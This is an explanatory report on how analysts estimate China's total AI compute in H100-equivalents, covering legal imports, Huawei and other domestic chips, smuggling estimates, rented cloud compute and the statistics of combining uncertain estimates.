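# Combining uncertain estimates of a country's AI compute into one total

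## What is being counted and in what unit

AI compute is the processing power of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Nobody outside a large country can observe its total directly, because companies buy these chips from several makers, resell them, smuggle them and rent them to one another, and few publish counts. Analysts therefore estimate the parts of a rival state's total and add them up. Nearly all the published work concerns China, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers and wants to know how much computing power reaches them anyway.

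In April 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total AI compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100e is the processing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The analyst Aqib Zakaria calculated the total by adding four categories.

| Category | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
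|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented cloud compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Legal imports are mostly Nvidia chips, many of which Nvidia weakened to stay within US export limits. Smuggled chips are the stronger models that those limits cover, and middlemen divert them from legitimate supply chains. Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of domestic production, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller firms make the rest. Rented cloud compute consists of chips in data centers abroad that Chinese customers pay to use remotely. It is the largest category and, by ChinaTalk's own account, the least certain.

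The total matters because of US export controls. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had built to comply with the earlier versions, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Diversion and resale* (2026). If China gets computing power by other routes, the controls achieve less than the trade figures suggest. The rules now also limit quantity. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits licensed shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of America's. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* notes that his later bill replaces this cap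 with a limit on the performance of each chip.

### Owned, located and usable

"China's compute" can mean the chips Chinese firms own, the chips located in China, or the chips Chinese firms can use. These totals differ by a million H100e or more.

Epoch AI's public data count compute by owner. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips that mainland companies bought through official channels, including Huawei's chips. Smuggled chips are in a separate category that is hidden by default. Rented compute appears in neither category, because Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it. Counting by owner instead of user can greatly change a company's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, and virtually all of it belonged to OpenAI's suppliers.

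A count by location includes legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. It should be close to a count by ownership, since Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are physically in China. The two counts differ when a Chinese firm builds its own data center abroad, for example in Malaysia. ChinaTalk puts such clusters in its remote category, so not everything in that category is strictly rented, and some chips could fit two categories.

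Only a count of usable compute assigns rented chips to the user's country. When ByteDance rents a cluster in Johor from Oracle, the owner is American, the site is Malaysian and the user is Chinese. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a count of usable compute. Unlike ownership totals, national totals for usable compute can add up to more than the world has, because American customers could rent much of the same capacity.

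ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in communicating with data centers abroad. That argument looks weak, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data center, so the distance to the customer hardly slows training. A commenter on the article suggested that limits on sending Chinese user data abroad are the more likely obstacle.

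Whether China's total includes rented compute can decide a policy question. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million H100e for the whole world. If we generously assume that the United States can use all the compute that China does not, China's 2.8 million H100e is about 16% of American compute, well over Moolenaar's proposed cap. Without rented compute, China has 1.8 million, or almost exactly 10%.

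Whether rented compute lies outside governed channels depends on the date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that the export regulations don't cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not legally import, subject to screening against sanctions lists and some limits on end use.

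On November 19, 2026, a new BIS rule restricted remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, for one data center or a linked group. Data centers already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

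Rented compute in a total for the end of 2025 was thus largely unlicensed and, on the usual reading, legal. For later dates, an analyst has to separate leases above the threshold from those below it. The classification of the older leases may also change, since Morrison Foerster says the rule contains contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

### Stocks, flows and chips that are not running

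A stock is the computing power accumulated by a given date, while a flow is the computing power acquired during a period. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a stock. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, has forecast a flow, estimating that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. If the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, as the closely related B200 is, this would add about 800,000 H100e to the existing stock. Grunewald excludes rented compute because renting does not confer ownership.

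Stocks of AI compute grow so fast that a figure means little without a date. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the stock at the end of a year arrived during that year, and a count six months old is too low by a factor of 1.8. For the flow of new compute, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the amount sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's stock may not have kept pace with the world's, but ChinaTalk's total still combines figures with different end dates. Its smuggling estimate runs to the end of 2025, while its counts for several smaller Chinese chipmakers stop around June of that year.

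The same number can also refer to different quantities. In October 2026 the Russian site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that China would have 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 from rented foreign compute alone. ChinaTalk's figure for all four categories is also 2.8 million, but only by coincidence.

Most published figures for chip stocks are cumulative sales. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts chips that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ignores retirements on the grounds that recent chips dominate a fast-growing stock, so losses among old ones barely change the total. ChinaTalk's figures support this, since losing all the legal imports from before October 2023, about 218,000 H100e, would reduce its total of 2.8 million by less than 8%. It would, however, remove almost half the compute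 in the legal imports category, so the omission matters more for that category than for the total. Smuggled chips may also fail sooner, since Nvidia would not service large clusters of them.

People in finance also disagree about how long AI chips last. The investor Michael Burry has accused the big technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules, understating the cost by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reports a rebuttal from the research firm Alpine Macro. Their dispute is mostly about what old chips are worth, whereas a count of working chips includes any chip that still runs, even if it has lost most of its value.

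Installation delays probably make a bigger difference than retirement. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chip is running. In its model of OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a central value of about one quarter. If a stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a lag of one quarter means that only about 74% of the delivered compute is running. The shortfall is smaller if China's stock has grown more slowly. ChinaTalk takes its counts of legal imports and of Huawei chips from Epoch AI, so those counts are also of deliveries.

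### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Adding unlike chips requires a common unit. To convert a batch of chips into H100e, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk apply this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion. The H20's is about 296 trillion, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,495,352 H20s sold to China therefore becomes 223,658 H100e. (Those digits come from multiplying unrounded estimates; nobody knows the number of H20s to the last chip.)

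Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can reverse a ranking, so a count alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled through 2025, less than a third of the number of H20s. But the smuggled chips come to about 660,000 H100e, roughly three times the total for the H20s, because many are B200s and other recent models.

The most important weakness of H100e is that it leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Running a finished model, called inference, means fetching billions of stored values from memory and doing only a few calculations on each, so bandwidth often limits the speed. Nvidia's H20 has unusually high bandwidth for its processing power. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, yet it counts as less than a sixth of an H100.

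In Grunewald's forecast for 2026, the expected acquisitions equal 320,000 B300s measured by processing power and 670,000 measured by memory bandwidth. Part of the gap comes from Nvidia's H200, which makes up about 60% of the forecast and has some 40% of the processing power of a B200 but 60% of the bandwidth. Both figures are valid, but an analyst who cares about training would lean toward the lower one, and an analyst who cares about serving models to many users would lean toward the higher.

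The choice of 8-bit operations also matters because H100e ignores that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers about twice as fast. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell chips are rated at 8 or 4 bits.

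Two countries with the same H100e total can differ in their ability to train large models. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and links between chips are much slower than the memory inside them. ChinaTalk describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with 300,000 of the best ones tightly connected in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all of them weak, and its 50,000 good ones are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models. The example is deliberately extreme, but China's actual stock, which includes 1.5 million H20s, does lean toward weaker chips.

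Finally, H100e is based on chips' rated specifications, and it is unclear how much of their rated performance Huawei's chips and software deliver in practice. Processing power is still probably the best single measure available, and most published estimates use it. But because of these limitations, a total in H100e should come with a breakdown by chip type, so that readers interested in inference or large training runs can weight the parts differently.

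### Reading a median and a 90% interval

These estimates are probability distributions. The estimator thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the estimator sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above. The interval is a judgment and covers only the uncertainties the estimator thought to include.

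ChinaTalk's interval extends 1 million below the median of 2.8 million and 2 million above it. It is more even in terms of factors, since the lower end is the median divided by 1.6 and the upper end is the median times 1.7. This shape is typical of quantities that an analyst knows only to within a multiplying factor. Analysts usually model such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The distribution never goes below zero and has a long tail toward high values.

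Suppose an analyst is estimating how much compute a smuggling network delivered (the numbers here are invented). The analyst thinks the network moved 100,000 chips, give or take a factor of 2, so the 90% interval runs from 50,000 to 200,000. The mix of chip models is also uncertain, so the average chip counts for 1.5 H100e, give or take a factor of 1.5, or from 1 to 2.25. Both quantities are lognormal, and their errors are independent.

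A Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertain estimates by repeated random sampling. The computer draws a random value from each estimate's distribution, perhaps 80,000 chips and 1.9 H100e per chip, and multiplies them to get 152,000 H100e. The next draw might be 170,000 chips at 1.2, which gives 204,000. After 200,000 draws, the number ChinaTalk used in its smuggling estimate, the computer sorts the results. The value halfway up the list is the median, and the values 5% and 95% of the way up bound the 90% interval.

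In this example, the median is about 150,000 H100e and the interval is about 67,000 to 335,000. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would give 50,000 to 450,000, which is too wide for a 90% interval because both inputs are seldom at the same extreme. The mean is about 169,000, higher than the median because the long upper tail raises it. Two analysts can therefore report different figures if one uses the mean and the other the median, even if they agree about everything else.

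ChinaTalk's overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is very close to the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. Adding the ends this way is appropriate only if the errors move together. The range spans only a factor of 2.7, although the article says it is confident in the total only to within a factor of ten and that much greater accuracy would be a shock.

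## Sales records and factory models for imported and domestic chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips of each model it has sold. To count legal imports, analysts therefore work backwards from money to chips. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe the version that Epoch AI uses and from which ChinaTalk takes its import figures. For each chip model, the calculation is:

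number of chips = Nvidia's compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ the average price per chip

Compute revenue is what Nvidia earns from data center chips and servers, excluding the cables and switches that connect them. Nvidia publishes this figure, and only 1 to 5% of it comes from software and cloud services. Each chip model's share comes mostly from remarks in earnings reports and calls, and prices come from press reports and analysts.

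For example, Nvidia sold the H20 to China from February 2024 to April 2025. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and the H20 was the model Nvidia made for China, so the H20's share of compute revenue was also about 13%, or $13.3 billion. Reported prices ran from $10,000 to $15,000, with a central value of about $12,200, so Nvidia sold about 1.09 million H20s that year. In the following quarter, the H20 brought in $4.6 billion, which at about $11,400 each means another 400,000 chips. The total of about 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure, which is expected if both estimates use the same inputs. Reuters reported a similar estimate from other analysts, of about 1 million H20s and more than $12 billion in 2024.

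Price is the weakest of the three inputs for the H20. The first year's revenue would correspond to 1.33 million chips at $10,000 each, or 890,000 at $15,000. But this gap of 440,000 chips amounts to only about 66,000 H100e, because each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e.

Dividing revenue incorrectly between chip models affects the compute estimate far less than the chip count, because stronger chips cost more. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 A800s at $12,000 each, or 33,000 H800s at $30,000 each. The A800s provide about 26,000 H100e of compute and the H800s 33,000. The H20 is an exception, since a billion dollars' worth provides only about 12,000 H100e, presumably because its buyers were paying for its memory.

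### Legal imports through 2025

ChinaTalk's total for legal imports has six parts, rounded here to the nearest thousand where they are large enough.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
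| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | until April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The sum is ChinaTalk's estimate of 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The upper end of that interval is only 1.4 times the lower end. The ratio is about 2 for domestic chips, 3 for rented compute and 7 for smuggled chips.

This precision has two causes. First, the sellers are listed companies that must report their revenue and had no reason to hide legal sales. Second, from October 2022 on, Nvidia designed separate models for China, so nearly all H800 and H20 sales were to China. But Nvidia sold the A100 everywhere, so analysts have to guess China's share. ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to this chip. Epoch AI's sales data also begin only in 2022, two years after the A100 came out.

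A chip model designed for one country may be sold in another. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China for a quarter after the April 2025 ban, but sold some of its stock elsewhere. Counting every H20 sold that quarter as Chinese would therefore have overstated China's purchases. The error is small in this case, but analysts should check the sales channel each time the rules change.

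In a worldwide check of the method, Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia's two main chip generations came within about 15% of the totals that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed, although Epoch AI later adjusted its price estimates to take those totals into account.

### Rival counts of Huawei's chips

After the H20 ban, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's output therefore matters more to the total than any import figure. The revenue method doesn't work for Huawei because the company does not disclose its Ascend sales in usable detail, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree.

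*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest figure for 2025 output, 805,000 Ascend chips. Of these, 653,000 were the newer 910C, which combines two compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations). The investment research firm Bernstein counted 700,000 Ascends, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs and gave no figure for the 910B. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 for all Ascends.

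In ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B counts for about 0.34 H100e and a 910C for about 0.77. These factors turn the rival counts into compute.

| Count for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 from 910Cs alone |
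| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |

SemiAnalysis counts only 15% more chips than Bernstein but over 40% more compute, because it thinks Huawei moved to the 910C faster.

The Commerce Department's figure may be consistent with the others. Josh You and colleagues suggest that it covers only chips made wholly within China's supply chain. Few Ascends were made that way. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US export controls. A 910B needs one die, so the chips SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 together would require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips fail in assembly. The TSMC dies alone could have supplied all of them. Whether chips made with those dies are domestic is a question of classification. If the department was counting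 only all-Chinese chips, 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right. If it meant every Ascend, its figure looks far too low. Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

Other counts also use different definitions. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice the 2025 number. A Bloomberg passage on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog explains that Huawei's projections included dies it already had in inventory and its own guesses about how many would fail, so the planned number is not a count of working chips. The SemiAnalysis article also came out in September 2025, so its 805,000 was partly a forecast.

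Epoch AI's own numbers have changed with its choice of source. For 2024, the Financial Times reported 200,000 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000. Epoch AI used 200,000 in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and about 400,000 in its later dataset.

For 2025, Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis on the 910C because it considers SemiAnalysis's work much more detailed and its knowledge of the industry better. Josh You and colleagues assume about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, with a range around each count. They also use a range for each chip's speed, since published figures for the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A Monte Carlo simulation gives 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

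Bernstein's count, about 390,000 H100e, is outside that interval. The simulation varies the number only a little around the estimate from the source the analyst picked, so it mostly leaves out the chance that the source misjudged the mix of models or the failure rate. If there is a one in ten chance that Bernstein is closer to the truth, the probability that the real figure is below 450,000 rises from 5% to about 14%, and the interval has to extend downward. Preferring SemiAnalysis is reasonable, but a range of plus or minus 16% is hard to defend when competent analysts differ by more than that.

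### The domestic total

ChinaTalk adopts Epoch AI's counts for 2024 and 2025 together, which give 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, or about 701,000 H100e. It then adds nine smaller chip designers, which contribute about 204,000 H100e:

- Alibaba's T-Head: 470,000 chips, 70,500 H100e
- Cambricon: 170,000 chips, 44,000 H100e
- Hygon: 160,000 chips, 27,000 H100e
- Baidu's Kunlunxin: 200,000 chips, 26,000 H100e
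- Enflame: 80,000 chips, 15,000 H100e
- Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren: 115,000 chips, 22,000 H100e

Firms such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, but ChinaTalk leaves them out because it could not find their specifications. If these chips are as weak as T-Head's, at 0.15 H100e each, every 10,000 of them would add only 1,500 H100e.

The total is 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1,100,000. ChinaTalk considers it more certain than the totals for smuggled and rented compute, because the numbers can come directly from company reports. This reasoning is fair for the smaller designers, since several plan to go public and will have to publish sales figures. It is less convincing for Huawei, which makes up 78% of the total, because its numbers come from outside analysts.

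Still, this interval reflects the disagreement better than Epoch AI's does. If Bernstein's count for 2025 replaced Epoch AI's, the total would be about 760,000, well inside the range. With the Commerce Department's count, it would be at most 530,000, just below the lower end. The range also extends further below the median than above it, whereas a lognormal distribution would extend further above. That seems right, because the median depends on the highest published Huawei count, so a correction is more likely to lower it.

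Epoch AI's smuggling report estimates that the nearly 300,000 H100e of documented diversion equals about a quarter of what China got through legal imports and domestic production. That implies roughly 1.2 million H100e from those two sources, compared with 1.36 million in ChinaTalk's count. The smaller designers could account for the difference, because Epoch AI's sales data do not track them.

### Memory as the bottleneck

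A forecaster has no sales to count and has to model the factory instead. Grunewald did this for Huawei's 2026 output. Besides its two dies, a 910C contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which memory chips sit on top of one another so that data can move quickly. Huawei can only build as many chips as the scarcer part allows:

910C output = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

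The packaging yield is the fraction of assembled chips that work. Epoch AI assumes 80% in its model. The examples below use that value and an assumed Huawei supply of 3 million dies, enough for 1.5 million chips.

With 2 million memory stacks, Huawei can make 250,000 chips, of which 200,000 work. With 7 million, it can make 875,000, of which 700,000 work. Memory limits output in both cases because Huawei has enough dies to use all of it.

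The low case matches the forecast by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. Reaching 7 million would take a large supply of foreign memory or a much faster start by CXMT. A large foreign supply was possible because Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Epoch AI's data on chip components support this account. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of world HBM supply that Epoch AI could not trace to the chip designers it tracks rose to about 38%. That share also includes any errors in Epoch AI's model, so it is weak evidence for the exact size of the stockpile.

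An analyst who finds both cases plausible has an input with two peaks, one near 2 million stacks and one near 7 million. Replacing it with the average, 4.5 million, gives 450,000 working chips. This is the mean output if the cases are equally likely, but neither case produces a total close to it. A moderate range around it, such as 350,000 to 550,000, would exclude both of the outcomes the analyst expects.

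If dies are scarce too, averaging the memory estimates first also gives the wrong mean. Suppose Huawei has only 1.2 million dies, enough for 600,000 chips. The low case still gives 200,000 working chips, but the high case now gives only 480,000 because there aren't enough dies to use all the memory. The mean of the two is 340,000, but using the average of 4.5 million stacks still gives 450,000, which is a third too high. That method counts the unusable surplus in the high case as if it could make up for the shortage in the low case. A simulation that draws one of the two cases in each run gets both the mean and the range right.

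### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a more detailed estimate, *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* It first estimates how much of the stockpile was left. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs.

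This remainder is sensitive to its inputs because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If Huawei received 90% of the stockpile, it had enough memory left for about 410,000 chips, but if it received 70%, it had enough for only 150,000. The remainder also depends on the disputed count for 2025, because every 910C that Huawei did not build that year left memory for one in 2026. An overcount for 2025 therefore tends to produce an undercount for 2026, and the two errors partly cancel in the stock at the end of 2026.

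Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e, from four supplies of memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips need no HBM. Huawei got around the bottleneck by designing a chip that uses memory it could get, though the chip has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Grunewald's formula still describes the 910C, which no longer makes up most of the output. A wider range for the number of memory stacks would not have captured this change, because the mistake was assuming that every chip needs eight stacks.

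Units nearly double from 2025, but compute grows by only about two thirds. The new 950 chips have smaller dies and each count for about half an H100, compared with roughly 0.8 of an H100 for a 910C.

The estimate is less certain than its breakdown suggests. The 750,000 comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled memory from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, and it calls the result a scenario. For Chinese HBM, it assumed that SemiAnalysis's factory capacity figures are the rates reached at the end of each year, and that a raw wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated 2026 output of chips with domestic HBM by three quarters. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure, like the 750,000, is based on the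 company's own expectations.

Huawei's output alone, at 880,000 H100e, would slightly exceed the roughly 800,000 that Grunewald expected China to acquire in 2026 from all the sources he counted.

### H200 imports in 2026

The H200 makes up 60% of Grunewald's forecast, which corresponds to roughly 480,000 chips. He mixed three scenarios for the H200, with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. As with the memory stacks, the average of such a mix can differ from the value in every scenario.

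The United States began to consider H200 export licenses case by case in January 2026, but *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments only in late August. Nvidia's outlook for the quarter to October 25 assumed no data center compute revenue from China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the company instead sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there that quarter and then stopped shipping. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

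The revenue method converts the $2.4 billion into 80,000 to 109,000 chips, using Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had approved ten buyers, so the total would be about 100,000 if all ten received that many. The two estimates are consistent and suggest that at most about 100,000 H200s had reached their buyers by early November, around a fifth of what Grunewald expected for the year.

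*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. At $25,600 each, these chips would cost about $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales to China in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not booked most of them as licensed sales to China in that quarter, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

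Grunewald's forecast was too low if the chips in Hong Kong count as imports, and much too high if they don't. A total of usable compute at the end of 2026 should exclude them, since nobody in mainland China can run them yet. But Beijing could change that by approving their release. An H200 counts as one H100e, so approval would add about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal imports through 2025. A forecast for 2027 should treat the release as a yes-or-no event and assign it a probability. Counting half the stockpile would repeat the mistake of averaging the memory stacks.

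## Court cases, gray-market surveys and trade data on smuggled chips

Nvidia's accounts record chips smuggled into China as ordinary sales to customers elsewhere. Typically, a shell company in Southeast Asia buys the chips and ships them on under a false description. The revenue method therefore includes them in the world total but not in China's. To estimate how many reach China, researchers use surveys of China's reseller market, records of investigations and court cases, and customs statistics.

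None of this evidence allows a physical count of smuggled chips. When researchers traced Western chips to Russia, they could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured. Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that nobody has comparable access in China.

### Vendors in the gray market

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so many resellers advertise openly and reporters can simply call them. Grunewald and Fist used such reporting to estimate smuggling in 2024. The core of their model, which they built for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is a multiplication:

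chips smuggled in a year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and made direct contact with 25 of them. The two researchers found a similar number by searching three Chinese websites. Some advertisers may have no chips or run several storefronts, while big dealers may not advertise. The model therefore uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, from about half to about double the number found.

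Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the low end of the range. The high end is 1,000 a month, because reporters had also heard of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some vendors described regular orders in the hundreds. Seventy vendors would sell about 14,000 chips a year at the low end and 840,000 at the high end.

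Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the second input, the average number of chips each vendor sold per month. If both inputs are lognormal and we treat 17 to 1,000 as a 95% interval, as Epoch AI does when it reuses the range, the product has a median of about 118,000 chips and a 90% interval of 19,000 to 750,000. Knowing that there were exactly 75 vendors would narrow that interval only to 21,000 to 650,000, while knowing that the average vendor sold 130 chips a month would narrow it to 59,000 to 235,000. A few reliable sales ledgers would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than a better census of vendors.

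The average number of chips sold per vendor is hard to estimate from news reports because a few large dealers dominate it. One deal for 4,800 chips equals a year's sales by 24 vendors who each sell 200. Reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which makes the typical vendor look too big. But the most professional smugglers may never talk to a reporter, and leaving them out makes the estimated average too low.

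### Cloud companies as fronts

Grunewald and Fist also modeled smuggling by cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that order chips for their own data centers and then ship some to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. In a mid-range case, three companies buy about 100,000 chips between them and send roughly 65,000 to China. They based the upper limit on orders on a guess that smugglers would stay below the size that attracts news coverage.

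The final estimate is a weighted mix of three scenarios, with a 75% chance that small vendors were the only major pathway in 2024, a 20% chance that both pathways operated, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong, which the model represents as noise. The median is about 140,000 chips, and the 90% interval is 17,000 to 772,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the interval.

The 20% weight looks too low in hindsight, at least for 2025. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, and in late 2025 Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. If those chips went to China, Megaspeed diverted about 37% of its imports, close to the low end of the model's assumed range for a cloud front.

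### What sellers and buyers reveal

Grunewald and Fist also counted 132 online listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying these averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips in December 2024.

The survey doesn't confirm the model's figure of 140,000, because the listings show chips on offer at one moment, while the model estimates chips sold over a year. A dealer who restocks four times a year sells far more than the listing shows, but one who advertises chips that a supplier has only promised sells less. Some listings are probably fake. The two researchers treat the survey mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems right.

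The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Such records name the buyer and the chip, so they are good evidence that a particular institution has banned hardware. They are almost no help in estimating total volume, because only public institutions publish these contracts and C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

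### Extending the vendor model to 2025

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e starts from the CNAS model. Zakaria took the model's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, counted each as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from his own simulation. Counting every chip as an H100 gives a high figure. Epoch AI converts the same 2024 estimate to 103,000 H100e because about a third of the chips are older A100s.

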